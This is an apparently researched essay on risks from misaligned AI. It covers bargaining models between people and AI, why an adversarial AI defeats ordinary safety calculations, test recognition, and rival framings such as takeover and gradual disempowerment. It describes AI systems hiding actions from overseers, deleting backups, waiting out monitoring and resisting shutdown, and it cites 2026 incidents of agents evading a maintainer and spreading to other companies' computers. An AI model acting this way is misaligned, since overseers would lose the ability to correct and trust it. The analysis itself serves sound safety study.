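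In the example, suppose trade is worth an extra 30 to each side. Peace then pays 80, which is more than the 70 from a surprise attack. Attacking makes sense only if a side thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will attack. If trade is worth an extra 130, that threshold rises to about 85 per cent. Trade therefore lets both sides tolerate much more fear of attack, though it doesn't remove that fear.

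People can trade with machines only if they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they could have it for longer than many expect, even if machines become better at every job. Suppose an hour of a machine's time is worth $1,000 when it does engineering, and a person takes an hour to sort parts that the machine could sort in 24 minutes. Sorting the parts itself would lose the machine $400 worth of engineering, so it could pay the person anything less than $400 and still come out ahead. Economists call this comparative advantage. The gain from trade depends on the machine's time being scarce. If the machine could have a sorting robot built and run for $1 an hour, it would never pay a person more than the robot would cost for the same work.

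Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay on stories of doom, thinks many misaligned machines would choose this peaceful route. In a 2024 post in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he predicted that they would campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property instead of overthrowing institutions. Later that year, he argued in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that machines without legal rights have every reason to hide their goals, because revealing them could lead to retraining or shutdown. People would then be stuck in an arms race of surveillance and deception. He points out that a machine of roughly human ability whose only goal was to make paperclips would take a big risk by stealing, because people might deactivate it. If the law let it own property, it could earn money and buy paperclips openly. He excludes machines that value theft for its own sake and doesn't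 propose giving up other controls.

One commenter on the essay replied that the same machine might get more paperclips if it could both own property and start a pandemic. In the commenter's example, a machine could double its wealth by secretly releasing a disease, with a 40 per cent chance of being caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, it would end up with 120 on average for every 100 it owned. Fearon's model implies that people and the machine could find a deal that both preferred to a pandemic. But that deal would amount to extortion, and the machine, or another one, could soon return with a larger demand.

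Barnett's paperclip example is convincing for a machine that people can reliably catch and punish. The commenter's example is about a machine that has a fair chance of escaping punishment. Contracts give that machine more to lose by cheating, but they don't on their own remove its reason to cheat.

### A ruler that needs its subjects

Economists have long studied a similar problem, because governments and bandits are often much stronger than the people they rob. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses this work to argue that a misaligned superintelligence might restrain itself even if no government could punish it. In the paper, the machine wants to make paperclips and needs zinc that people own.

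If several equally strong machines each control an area, people can move their zinc production away from one that takes too much. A patient machine therefore takes only as much as people will put up with. A single machine that people can't leave still has to consider how much zinc it will get in later years. Suppose it can either take a tax of 40 every year, or seize 100 this year and get only 10 in each later year because people have little reason to work. Taxing is better for the machine if it values next year's zinc at more than two thirds of the same amount today. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

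The hardest case is a machine with only one chance to take anything. People could then produce just enough zinc for themselves, since the machine can't steal what doesn't exist yet. If it wanted them to produce more, it would have to pay in advance. Thompson takes this idea from a study of how producers dealt with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. The paper concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the machine, they can't leave, and the machine doesn't care about the future.

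Thompson warns that training machines to be short-sighted could therefore backfire, but in Saklakov's model short-sighted machines are the safe ones. The results are compatible because the models cover different moments. Saklakov's machine is deciding whether to seize power, which is worth more to it if it is patient. In Thompson's case of a single ruler, the machine already has all the power, and a patient machine values its subjects more. So a short-sighted machine might be unlikely to take over but especially dangerous if it did.

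Thompson's argument works well against the claim that a powerful, misaligned machine would automatically kill everyone. It gives much less reason to doubt that such a machine would disempower people. Thompson accepts that the machine might in effect be a slave-owner that provided food, health care and education because healthy workers produce more. The argument also holds only if people remain the best source of zinc. If the machine could use its own robots to get 60 a year from the same mines, it would have no reason to settle for a tax of 40, however patient it was.

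### Leaving people alone

Some people expect machines and humans to avoid or ignore each other most of the time, as many species do. Ethiopian wolves walk through herds of gelada monkeys without attacking the young, apparently because they catch more rodents there. People could probably wipe out many kinds of jellyfish if they made it a priority, but swimmers find it easier to stay away from them, and ignore most plankton. Greater ability makes it easier to exterminate a rival, but also easier to avoid one or work with it, so on this view there is no reason to expect extermination to become more common.

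This usefully corrects the idea that stronger creatures always destroy weaker ones, but the examples are mostly of species that have little that people want. Where people want the land, as in rainforests, their indifference to the species living there has often been fatal. People might also build a rival machine, and jellyfish pose no comparable threat to humans. Avoidance is most plausible for a machine that needs little, like the caretaker, and only if it doesn't expect people to build a rival.

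### When the machine no longer needs people

Mohseni's paper responds directly to the hope that trade will protect people. Fearon's model compares peace with war, whereas Mohseni compares a peaceful deal with life before AI. A deal that is better for people than war could still leave them worse off than if they had never built the machine.

The model divides one unit of resources, such as land and energy, between people and an AI. It has the following main variables:

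- **Capability (κ)** is how much of its goal the AI achieves with one unit of resources when it has people's help.
- **Independence (θ)** is the fraction of that productivity the AI would keep without people's help. At 0 it can do nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
- **The working share (x̄)** is the share of resources that people need to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going.
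- **The break-even share (x_h)** is the share that would leave people as well off as they were before AI, when they had everything.
- **Alignment (α)** is how much weight the AI gives to people's welfare compared with its own goal.

Suppose the AI gives no weight to people's welfare and would lose nothing in a conflict. Suppose it also makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so people need only a quarter of them to be as well off as before. Keeping people working takes less, say a tenth of the resources.

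If the AI's independence, θ, is 0.6, it can achieve 0.6κ alone with all the resources. If it gives people 30 per cent and they help, it achieves 0.7κ, so both sides are better off than they would be without each other. If θ is 0.8, the AI can achieve 0.8κ alone but only 0.75κ with people's help after giving them the quarter they need, so no deal can leave both sides better off. Such a deal is possible in this example only if θ is below 0.75, and in general only if θ is less than 1 minus the larger of x̄ and x_h.

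The AI's capability, κ, does not affect this result, because it multiplies both what the AI can do alone and what it can do with help. An AI that became ten times as capable but still depended on people for half of its productivity would have as much reason to trade as before. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on human labour, chips and power, as well as how capable they are.

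An independence below 0.75 makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee one. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people only enough to keep them working, or what they could get without a deal if that was more. Suppose that in the example people would lose at least half of what they had before AI if relations broke down. They would then accept the one-tenth share needed to keep them working, which in Mohseni's formula gives them only about half of their former welfare.

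Competition among machines protects people in Thompson's model, but it has limits here too. Rival AIs would bid for people's help only up to what it was worth. At an independence of 0.8, that is 20 per cent of the resources, still less than the quarter people need. Competition among people would reduce their share further. If several countries can supply the same technicians, the AI can play them off against each other until none gets more than it would without a deal. People could avoid this only if they bargained together or if the AI depended on something that only one group could supply.

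People could also get a better deal by threatening damage. If a conflict would reduce the AI's output by 20 per cent, people could keep their quarter even at an independence of 0.9, because 0.1 + 0.2 is more than 0.25. But if the AI's output grew tenfold and people could do no more damage than before, the loss would shrink to 2 per cent and the threat would no longer be enough. This would be deterrence rather than partnership, since an AI that gave people a share only because of the threat would do better without them.

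Once the AI needs nothing from people and can ignore their threats, only its concern for them can keep them as well off as before. In Mohseni's model, that concern, α, must then be greater than κx_h ÷ (κx_h + b), where κ is the AI's capability, x_h is the break-even share, and b is people's welfare before AI, about 0.63. If x_h is a quarter, the minimum α is about 0.80 when κ is 10 and 0.98 when κ is 100, because a more capable AI sacrifices more of its goal for every hectare it leaves to people. The exact numbers depend on the choice of units, and the rise with κ depends on the AI having a goal like the maximiser's, for which more is always better. If technology reduced the share that people need as fast as it increased the AI's capability, the minimum would stay at 0.80.

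An AI that cares about people might still lose out to others that keep more for themselves. Suppose aligned systems give people 25 per cent of their resources and misaligned systems give them nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 40 per cent of the resources of each one they catch, misaligned systems lose 20 per cent on average. That is less than the 25 per cent aligned systems give away, so the misaligned ones spread.

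Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that machines depend less on people as they become more capable. If new jobs that only people could do kept appearing, trade could protect people indefinitely. Mohseni also accepts that if a machine could get everything it wanted without taking anything people have, people would keep what they had before AI, even after trade ended. The pessimistic result holds only if the machine competes with people for resources, which it could do without war by outbidding them for land and energy.

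In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a sufficiently capable machine would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. People keep cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful to them. They kept horses for a similar reason until cars came along, and then the number of horses fell dramatically. The remaining horses are kept because some people like them, so Soares thinks people would likewise survive only if the machine cared about having them around.

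This is a strong objection to relying on comparative advantage, because it removes the scarcity that argument depends on. Salib and Goldstein don't really dispute it. As Mohseni notes, they set aside the most capable machines, which "may simply not need anything from humans". But the objection applies to a machine that can already replace people cheaply, and it doesn't show how soon that would be possible. Even if trade ended, people wouldn't have to die, because a powerful machine might give up extremely little by leaving them alone.

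In a comment on the essay, Christiano says that small loss could matter a great deal if powerful machines were fighting each other. Growing a few days faster could win one of them a much larger share of everything, so it might seize resources that people needed to live. At the time, he thought this was the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Thompson treats rival machines as a protection because people can move from one to another, but if Christiano is right, that protection lasts only while the machines are at peace.

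Mohseni advises using the time before machines become independent. An agreement that binds a machine's later behaviour would be easiest to get while people can still halt its development, since any later deal will reflect the machine's greater strength. In the two-period example, such an agreement would have made the promise of 40 believable and removed people's reason to strike first. But the agreement would have to keep binding a machine that might by then be able to outthink whoever enforced it.

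## How this hazard differs from an ordinary technological one

Engineers rarely have to worry that a hazard will outwit them. Carlsmith gives the example of nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and to stop from spreading, but isn't trying to spread. The damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown is passive in the same way. A machine that sought power would be an adversarial hazard, meaning that it could anticipate countermeasures and act to defeat them, perhaps with more intelligence than the people trying to stop it.

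The contrast combines several claims that could be true or false separately. A lithium cell in the battery laboratory can catch fire again hours after firefighters have put it out, but not because they have left. It burns the same way in a test chamber as in a warehouse, and gives off the same smoke whether or not there is a detector. By contrast, a research system whose goal required it to keep running could predict that the engineer would cut its budget, and open a second account beforehand. It could keep the spending out of the logs and behave impeccably during a safety inspection. It could also wait until the engineer was on holiday, then destroy the backups first so that nobody could undo what it did next.

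Carlsmith thinks that systems that don't seek power could still do a lot of harm. But they could do only as much harm as their existing power allows, and they wouldn't resist when people tried to take that power away. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain them in time than with power-seeking systems.

### What an opponent does to a safety calculation

Safety engineers often estimate risks by multiplying probabilities. If a plant has five safeguards, and each stops 90 per cent of random faults independently of the others, the chance of a fault getting past all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A plant with 1,000 faults a year would average one serious accident a century.

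An opponent that can examine a million independent routes, each with the same 1 in 100,000 chance of being open, should find about ten that are open. A sixth safeguard as good as the others would still leave about one open route. The plant would need eleven safeguards to bring the risk back down to 1 in 100,000.

A million random faults would also cause about ten accidents, but at 1,000 faults a year they would take a thousand years to occur, and the engineers could close each hole after the accident that revealed it. An opponent might check a million routes in a day, find all ten holes without causing an accident, and then use the best one on the night when the fewest people are at work.

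The result also depends on the safeguards being independent. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, the figure is 1 in 10, the same as for a single safeguard. Dung and Mai also compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share weaknesses. Shared weaknesses make joint failure more likely even without an opponent, and an opponent can deliberately look for them.

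The opponent benefits if the routes are independent of each other. If all million routes depend on getting past the same barrier, it effectively has only one chance.

The machine must also be able to search for weaknesses without anyone noticing. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, and people then shut it down, its chance of getting through first would fall from near certainty to about 1 in 1,000. Detecting failed attempts would therefore reduce the risk more than adding several safeguards. But this works only if the machine has to test the real safeguards. A machine that could study their design, or practise on a copy as the program that beat KataGo did, would make its mistakes where nobody could see them.

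### Why a clean record can mislead

People usually judge how dangerous a technology is by how often it has gone wrong. If a machine has run for 3,000 days without an incident, it almost certainly doesn't go wrong at random an average of once every 100 days, because a machine that did would have less than a one in a trillion chance of lasting that long.

The record is much less informative if the alternative is a machine waiting for an opportunity. Suppose the machine is initially equally likely to be trustworthy or waiting. A waiting machine that never gives itself away produces the same clean record as a trustworthy one, so after 3,000 days the odds are still even. If a waiting machine instead gave itself away once in 1,000 days on average, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 days undetected. A clean record would then reduce the probability that the machine was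 waiting from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent.

A machine's clean record is better evidence of safety if the machine would be bad at waiting for a chance to seek power, and Carlsmith expects machines to get better at waiting. He thinks weaker systems will probably seek power where people can catch them, which would give useful warnings. More capable systems would give fewer warnings, whether or not anyone had fixed the underlying problem. The period of clumsy attempts could be very short, because a system that understands the benefits of power may soon understand the consequences of getting caught.

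Repairs can make the record even harder to interpret. Carlsmith points out that if developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect.

A system can evade a test without planning to. Carlsmith quotes an account of an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms copied themselves. After each mutation, Ofria's program measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there. Ofria then varied the test so that they couldn't easily recognise it. They evolved to copy themselves faster only some of the time, which let some of them pass the test.

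AI systems can recognise tests too. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in one of his Hinton Lectures that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith says the main difficulty is that people can't safely and directly test whether they have succeeded. A direct test would mean giving the machine a real chance to take control and seeing whether it declined. Any safer test leaves out that chance. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares such a test to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion.

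### When the first large failure may be the last

Aviation became safe partly because people learned from crashes. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that the same flight-control software had contributed to both. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and Boeing changed the design. Carlsmith puts the direct cost at about $20 billion, and thinks the prospect of such losses gives companies a strong reason to be careful. But this way of learning requires that investigators, regulators and manufacturers survive the accident, and that they can keep the faulty machine out of use.

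Carlsmith compares a power-seeking machine to an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone. A building that stored such a virus should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, which nobody expects of a bridge. He finds the safety record of nuclear plants and high-security biological laboratories far from comforting.

Yudkowsky argues that people will get only one real attempt at building a superintelligence, even if they have a plan for correcting mistakes. In 1982, engineers sent new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to help its ageing battery. The software accidentally overwrote the code that pointed the antenna, so they could never send another update. NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had built up in its pipes over eleven months in space. Tests on Earth could not fully reproduce those conditions. Similarly,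 Yudkowsky says, people will have to base any theory of how to survive a machine that could kill everyone on experiments with machines that lack that ability.

Other researchers had objected to earlier versions of this argument. Christiano, quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, complained that Yudkowsky often confuses having to get the first critical attempt right with being unable to learn anything beforehand. In the essay, Yudkowsky accepts that earlier experience helps, as it helped NASA, but doubts that it will help enough. One participant in the discussion replied that the dispute is therefore about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones, and that the essay can't settle this. That seems right, since the space probes show that careful people can fail at a first attempt, but not how often they do.

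People also sometimes succeed at the first attempt. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, gives the Moon landing as an example and says people usually do this by first working in safer situations that are similar enough. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. The Moon's gravity was the same in the rehearsal and the landing, but a machine might stop behaving as it did in tests once it could defeat humans.

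Carlsmith also asks whether there has to be a critical attempt, which he defines as the first time AI systems could disempower everyone if they tried. He thinks people should try to ensure that no single system is ever in that position, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Groups of systems are harder to deal with because people may need some AI systems to restrain others, and all of them might join forces. Systems could also overwhelm people without coordinating. If two escaped six months apart, people might deal with the first before the second got out, but they would have much less chance if the escapes were only days apart.

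Even after one success, people would have to succeed again if developers built a more capable machine. If each of fifty new generations of machine carried a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the overall risk would be about 40 per cent.

The argument about a single attempt doesn't imply that the technical problem can't be solved. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't consider any of the difficulties he listed impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

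### What accident research already covers

Safety researchers have long studied failures more complicated than a broken part. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex and so tightly connected that small failures will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before the operators understand what is happening. Adding safeguards can make this worse, because each one makes the system more complicated.

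The engineer Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as contact with the ground and switched off the engines too early. The sensors and engines may have worked perfectly. An engineer using Leveson's approach would ask which commands could be dangerous in which circumstances, and what might cause the software to issue them.

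Much of what went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026 would fit these theories well. Leveson and William Young have also extended her approach to deliberate attacks, reasoning that a system should stay safe whether an accident or an attacker disturbs it. Accident analysis can therefore build on existing work when the danger comes from a machine.

An opponent makes two of safety engineering's usual assumptions unreliable. In Perrow's accidents, an unlikely combination of failures happens by chance, but an opponent can arrange it. In Leveson's approach, operators depend on an accurate picture of what the system is doing, which an opponent can falsify. The Stuxnet worm showed operators recordings of normal readings while it damaged Iranian centrifuges. Humans had planned that deception, but a sufficiently capable machine could plan one itself and adapt it when an operator became suspicious.

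Even passive technology can surprise its designers badly. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls Castle Bravo, a 1954 American bomb test that yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. The designers had misunderstood how part of the fuel would react. But the fuel would have reacted the same way in any comparable test, so they could discover the mistake by measuring.

### Security, terrorism and disease

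Carlsmith considers computer security perhaps the closest existing comparison, because its practitioners already plan for opponents. Even if nobody has broken a password system yet, they don't assume it is safe, and they consider what an attacker who had read the manual would try next.

Much of computer security depends on developers fixing holes after someone finds them. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* that methods of attack develop faster than methods of defence. People have lived with this because they could recover from the attacks. Schneier warns that failing to act in advance becomes fatal once a single successful attack could destroy humanity.

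Terrorists, unlike floods, can respond to a safeguard by changing their methods, so measuring one safeguard by itself can give a false impression. In 1993, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors at airports had reduced hijackings, but that other kinds of hostage-taking had increased. Anyone who counted only hijackings would have overestimated how much safer people were.

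Diseases fall between floods and terrorists. Carlsmith accepts that pathogens are a closer comparison than contamination, since they multiply and adapt, but says they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. A virus can evolve to escape a vaccine because variants that escape it infect more people. Evolution can also favour a long infection without symptoms, as with HIV, but only because such infections have already helped earlier viruses to spread. It can't prepare for a vaccine that scientists are still designing, or hold back a useful mutation until the hospitals are full, whereas a machine that plans could do the equivalent of both.

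Like evolution, AI training can favour behaviour that gets past a test without anyone intending this, as happened in Ofria's experiment. A system might therefore be hard to test even before it could plan anything like a takeover. At that stage, the methods epidemiologists use against evolving diseases might help more than those of counter-terrorism.

### Whether there is an opponent

The comparison with contamination assumes a machine that opposes people, so it can't show that anyone will build one. A 2025 review in Lawfare similarly calls the central thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven, partly because nobody has established how hard it is to give machines the intended goals.

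Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* that someone who doubts machines will ever be able to disempower people can still agree that, if they could, it would be frightening to rely on them not to. This is a sensible reason to prepare, but how much preparation is justified still depends on how likely the danger is.

The reply doesn't assume that machines have human desires, since a chess program can aim at checkmate without wanting it. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares the risk to that of a military coup, which is hard to observe because its planners conceal it.

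If a machine waiting for its chance, like someone plotting a coup, would behave as well as a safe one, then no amount of good behaviour could refute the fear. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this complaint. But the fear does imply that systems still bad at hiding should sometimes get caught, and that their behaviour should change when they think nobody is watching. If researchers looked hard for such signs in many increasingly capable systems and kept finding none, the case for a hidden opponent would weaken.

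*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that failures look like ordinary faults. It examines whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. For example, two machines might both be meant to hit zero on a scale. One always lands on 3, while the other lands on 3 half the time and on −3 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first machine's error is all bias, because it misses in the same way every time. The second machine's error is all variance, because its results average to zero.

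Hägele and colleagues gave models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and measured what share of the error came from variance between attempts. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the tasks included science questions, programming and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger that share was, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. The researchers predict that future failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents and are less likely to involve the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

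Two replies on the forum LessWrong dispute this conclusion. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's technical measure of incoherence isn't what people normally mean by the word. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle whether the paper's conclusion is correct.

The objection to the measure is important because varied behaviour can serve a constant goal. A burglar who tries a different window every night still has the same aim. The measure is also a proportion, so variance's share can rise even as a model makes fewer errors of both kinds. And the multiple-choice questions gave models little reason to oppose anyone, so they provide little evidence of how a model would treat a person who blocked it.

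Still, random mistakes would make a long secret plan much harder. If a machine had a 1 per cent chance of ruining its plan at each step, it would complete 300 steps only about 5 per cent of the time, unless it could notice and correct its mistakes. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several attempts reduced incoherence. This would help a company make its products reliable, but it might equally help a machine carry out a plan.

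The incidents of 2026 include both blunders, such as the false tip to the police, and deliberate evasion, such as the agent that hid its actions from a software maintainer. Not every AI failure is therefore the work of an opponent, but planning for an AI that acts as an opponent should begin before a superintelligence exists.

### Safeguards that help in either case

Many precautions are useful whoever is right about this. A system without the password to the payroll can't delete it by accident or steal from it. Logs and backups that the system can't alter help investigators after a software fault, and make it harder for a machine to hide what it has done or make the damage permanent. Shutdown procedures that staff have practised also help in both cases.

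Dung and Mai argue that developers should often prefer a less reliable safeguard if it fails in different circumstances from the others. Suppose a company has a safeguard that fails 10 per cent of the time. If it added one that failed only 5 per cent of the time, but always in cases where the first failed too, both would fail together 5 per cent of the time. If it instead added an independent safeguard that failed 20 per cent of the time, both would fail together only 2 per cent of the time.

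Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes giving top priority to safeguards that let developers catch and correct a misaligned model after building or even deploying it. Such safeguards would also help with ordinary faults, but they need time to work. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described his examples as cases where a system went off course faster than anyone could correct it. Slower deployment leaves more time for correction. Christiano thinks developers' current means of slowing down may already be inadequate, so he wants them to slow down now, until they have built the means to slow down later.

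The two views conflict on what to do after someone finds a fault. Aviation investigators publish their findings so that every airline can learn from them, and engineers normally fix a bug as soon as they find it. With an AI system, later models may learn to recognize tests from published scenarios, and training against every detected lie may leave only the undetected ones. Developers could keep some tests secret and never train a model on their results. This would waste a little useful data if the failures are ordinary faults, but if they aren't, the secret tests may be the only ones whose results are still informative.

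## Rival descriptions of the risk and the estimates attached to them

How developers should handle a fault depends on whether they think they face an opponent or a defective product. Researchers disagree about which it is, and about who or what would do the damage. The table compares five common descriptions of the risk.

| Description | Who or what acts | Harm | Warning signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
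| Takeover | Machines with goals of their own | People can no longer stop the machines, and may die | Deception, resistance to shutdown, collecting access without permission | Better training, tight control, slower development |
| Careless builders | Companies and governments | A disaster that reasonable care would have prevented | Skipped tests, weak security, ignored warnings from staff | Regulation, inspection, liability |
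| New species | A growing population of machines | People lose their dominant place on Earth | Machines that earn money, copy themselves and need people less each year | Keep machines dependent on people, or don't build them |
| Normal technology | People and organisations using a tool | Accidents, misuse, concentrated power | Harm in actual use | Audits, fail-safes, resilient institutions |
| Gradual disempowerment | Companies, states and cultures that no longer need people | People lose influence without a fight | Falling wages and tax revenue from workers, decisions that no person reviews | International coordination, institutions that keep people influential |

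Christiano sees the outline of a takeover in the attack on Hugging Face, while Guerrero-Saade sees negligence. Both could be right, because poor security could give a misaligned machine the opportunity to take over.

### Hostile or indifferent machines

In the takeover description, safeguards that work against accidents might fail because the machine looks for gaps in them. The machine need not be malicious. In an old blog post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought it more likely that a machine "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other goal.

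In November 2026 Russell described a sudden version of the risk to NDTV, in which machines that saw people as a threat might block the Sun's radiation until Earth froze, or remove the oxygen from the air. He also said observation shows that AI systems have a "very strong self-preservation instinct". That claim goes beyond the evidence, because clearer instructions stopped the models that Google DeepMind tested from resisting shutdown.

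This description largely omits the managers who decide how much control to give a machine. One that already runs a company's servers, pays its bills and writes its emails has much less left to seize than one in a sealed laboratory.

### Careless builders

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. It separates harms that builders intend from three kinds that they do not intend. A system can have a much bigger effect than its builders expected, as when a research prototype leaks from a laboratory. A product that its builders expected to be important can turn out worse than they expected. A company can know that its product does harm and continue because the product is profitable.

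The attack on Hugging Face fits the first kind, since OpenAI did not expect an internal test to affect another company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, alleges something closer to the third kind. *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, published by Tom's Hardware, quotes him accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

Blaming the builders is practical because regulators can make a company improve its security without first settling what goals machines have. This description also covers disasters in which the machine has no unintended goal. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that even if developers solved the problem of misaligned goals, an ordinary malfunction could cause people to lose control of a system with enough access.

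Careful builders can fail too, as KataGo's developer did. There may also be no single builder to blame. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People could reverse the damage, but Critch and Russell doubt that this will always be possible.

### A new species

Some people compare advanced AI to a species that could displace humans, as Russell does with his gorilla problem. In Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the experts most worried about control tended to see future AI systems as more like species than tools.

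The comparison is useful because one species can displace another without planning to. If a million AI workers doubled every year, they would outnumber people after about thirteen years. Companies might favour the systems that earned the most and use the earnings to run more copies, without any machine deciding to get rid of people. People's dependence on these systems could then make the change hard to reverse. Critch and Russell mention ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees that feed them.

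Russell asked NDTV how people could "retain power forever over entities more powerful than human beings". The question suits machines that already have power of their own better than machines that people can still choose not to copy. An AI system needs chips and electricity that other people own, and its developers select its traits. Dogs are also a different species, and people bred them to be useful. The comparison with another species therefore fits best at a late stage, when machines can build and maintain their own hardware, and it doesn't explain how they would reach that stage.

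### A normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison of AI to a species. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world but did not escape human control. They offer this view as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

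Their prediction depends on the difference between inventing something and putting it to use. In a presentation of the argument, Narayanan separates four stages: new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Language models are a method, and a code editor built on them is a product. Early adoption is when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and adaptation comes later, when people and organisations change how they work. Electric motors similarly brought factories large gains only after owners had redesigned their buildings around them. If AI spreads at a similar pace, institutions will have time to respond to problems.

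Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a machine's capability from its power. A system that is allowed to spend only $500 a day can't empty the battery laboratory's account directly, however clever it is. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, their methods of control include audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and giving each system only the access it needs. They would rather make society resilient than restrict AI to a few trusted organisations, because restriction concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

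In September 2025 they published a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Interest in their essay had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. They found the surge strange, because one product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. AI's successes in mathematics do not refute their view either, since a machine can prove theorems long before hospitals or ministries reorganise around it.

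The events of July 2026 are a better test, with mixed results. OpenAI's agents moved through other companies' computers without anyone adopting them first, so slow adoption does not always protect people. But the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would have helped a great deal, because OpenAI's standard monitoring was not running.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that *AI as Normal Technology* moves too quickly from the claim that AI's effects will be gradual to the claim that AI is like earlier technologies. The objection is sound, because slow change gives people time to respond but doesn't guarantee that they will, and they might lose control slowly.

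### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile machine. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to care what people want. Those reasons weaken as AI takes over the work.

A general strike would be a disaster for a government that gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If automated companies later paid 95 per cent of the taxes, the same strike would threaten at most 5 per cent of its revenue. People could still vote, but a government that ignored them would have less to fear. Such changes could also reinforce each other, for example if automated companies paid for political campaigns and AI systems wrote most of what voters read.

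Critch and Russell tell a story about how this might end. Companies adopt software that manages staff, and those that insist on human managers can't keep up. Automated firms in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with each other. For years their products are cheap and most people live better. Then the firms start to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people depend on them too much to agree on when to stop them. In the best case, people shut the firms down and endure decades of hardship. In the worst, they fight the firms or die before they can organise.

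Under this description, making every machine obey its owner might not be enough, because each company in the story could have the software it asked for. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption would cause that loss by itself.

The argument's weak point is the long period in which people could still intervene. While wages supply 60 per cent of the revenue, voters have plenty of power to tax automated companies or protect their own position. The argument needs a reason why they would wait too long, such as competition between countries or the pleasant early years in Critch and Russell's story. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points to another assumption, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. An economy in which many people had lost their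 incomes might not keep paying for ever-larger data centres.

The remedies are also harder to specify than a fix to one model. Kulveit and colleagues call for more research, international coordination, regulation and major changes to society. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would have to happen after companies build the systems, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs.

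### What official texts call loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, has a demanding definition of loss of control: AI systems must operate outside anyone's control, and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible" (quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026). The 2025 edition required that there be no clear path to regaining control, so the new wording more clearly includes disasters from which people could recover with great difficulty.

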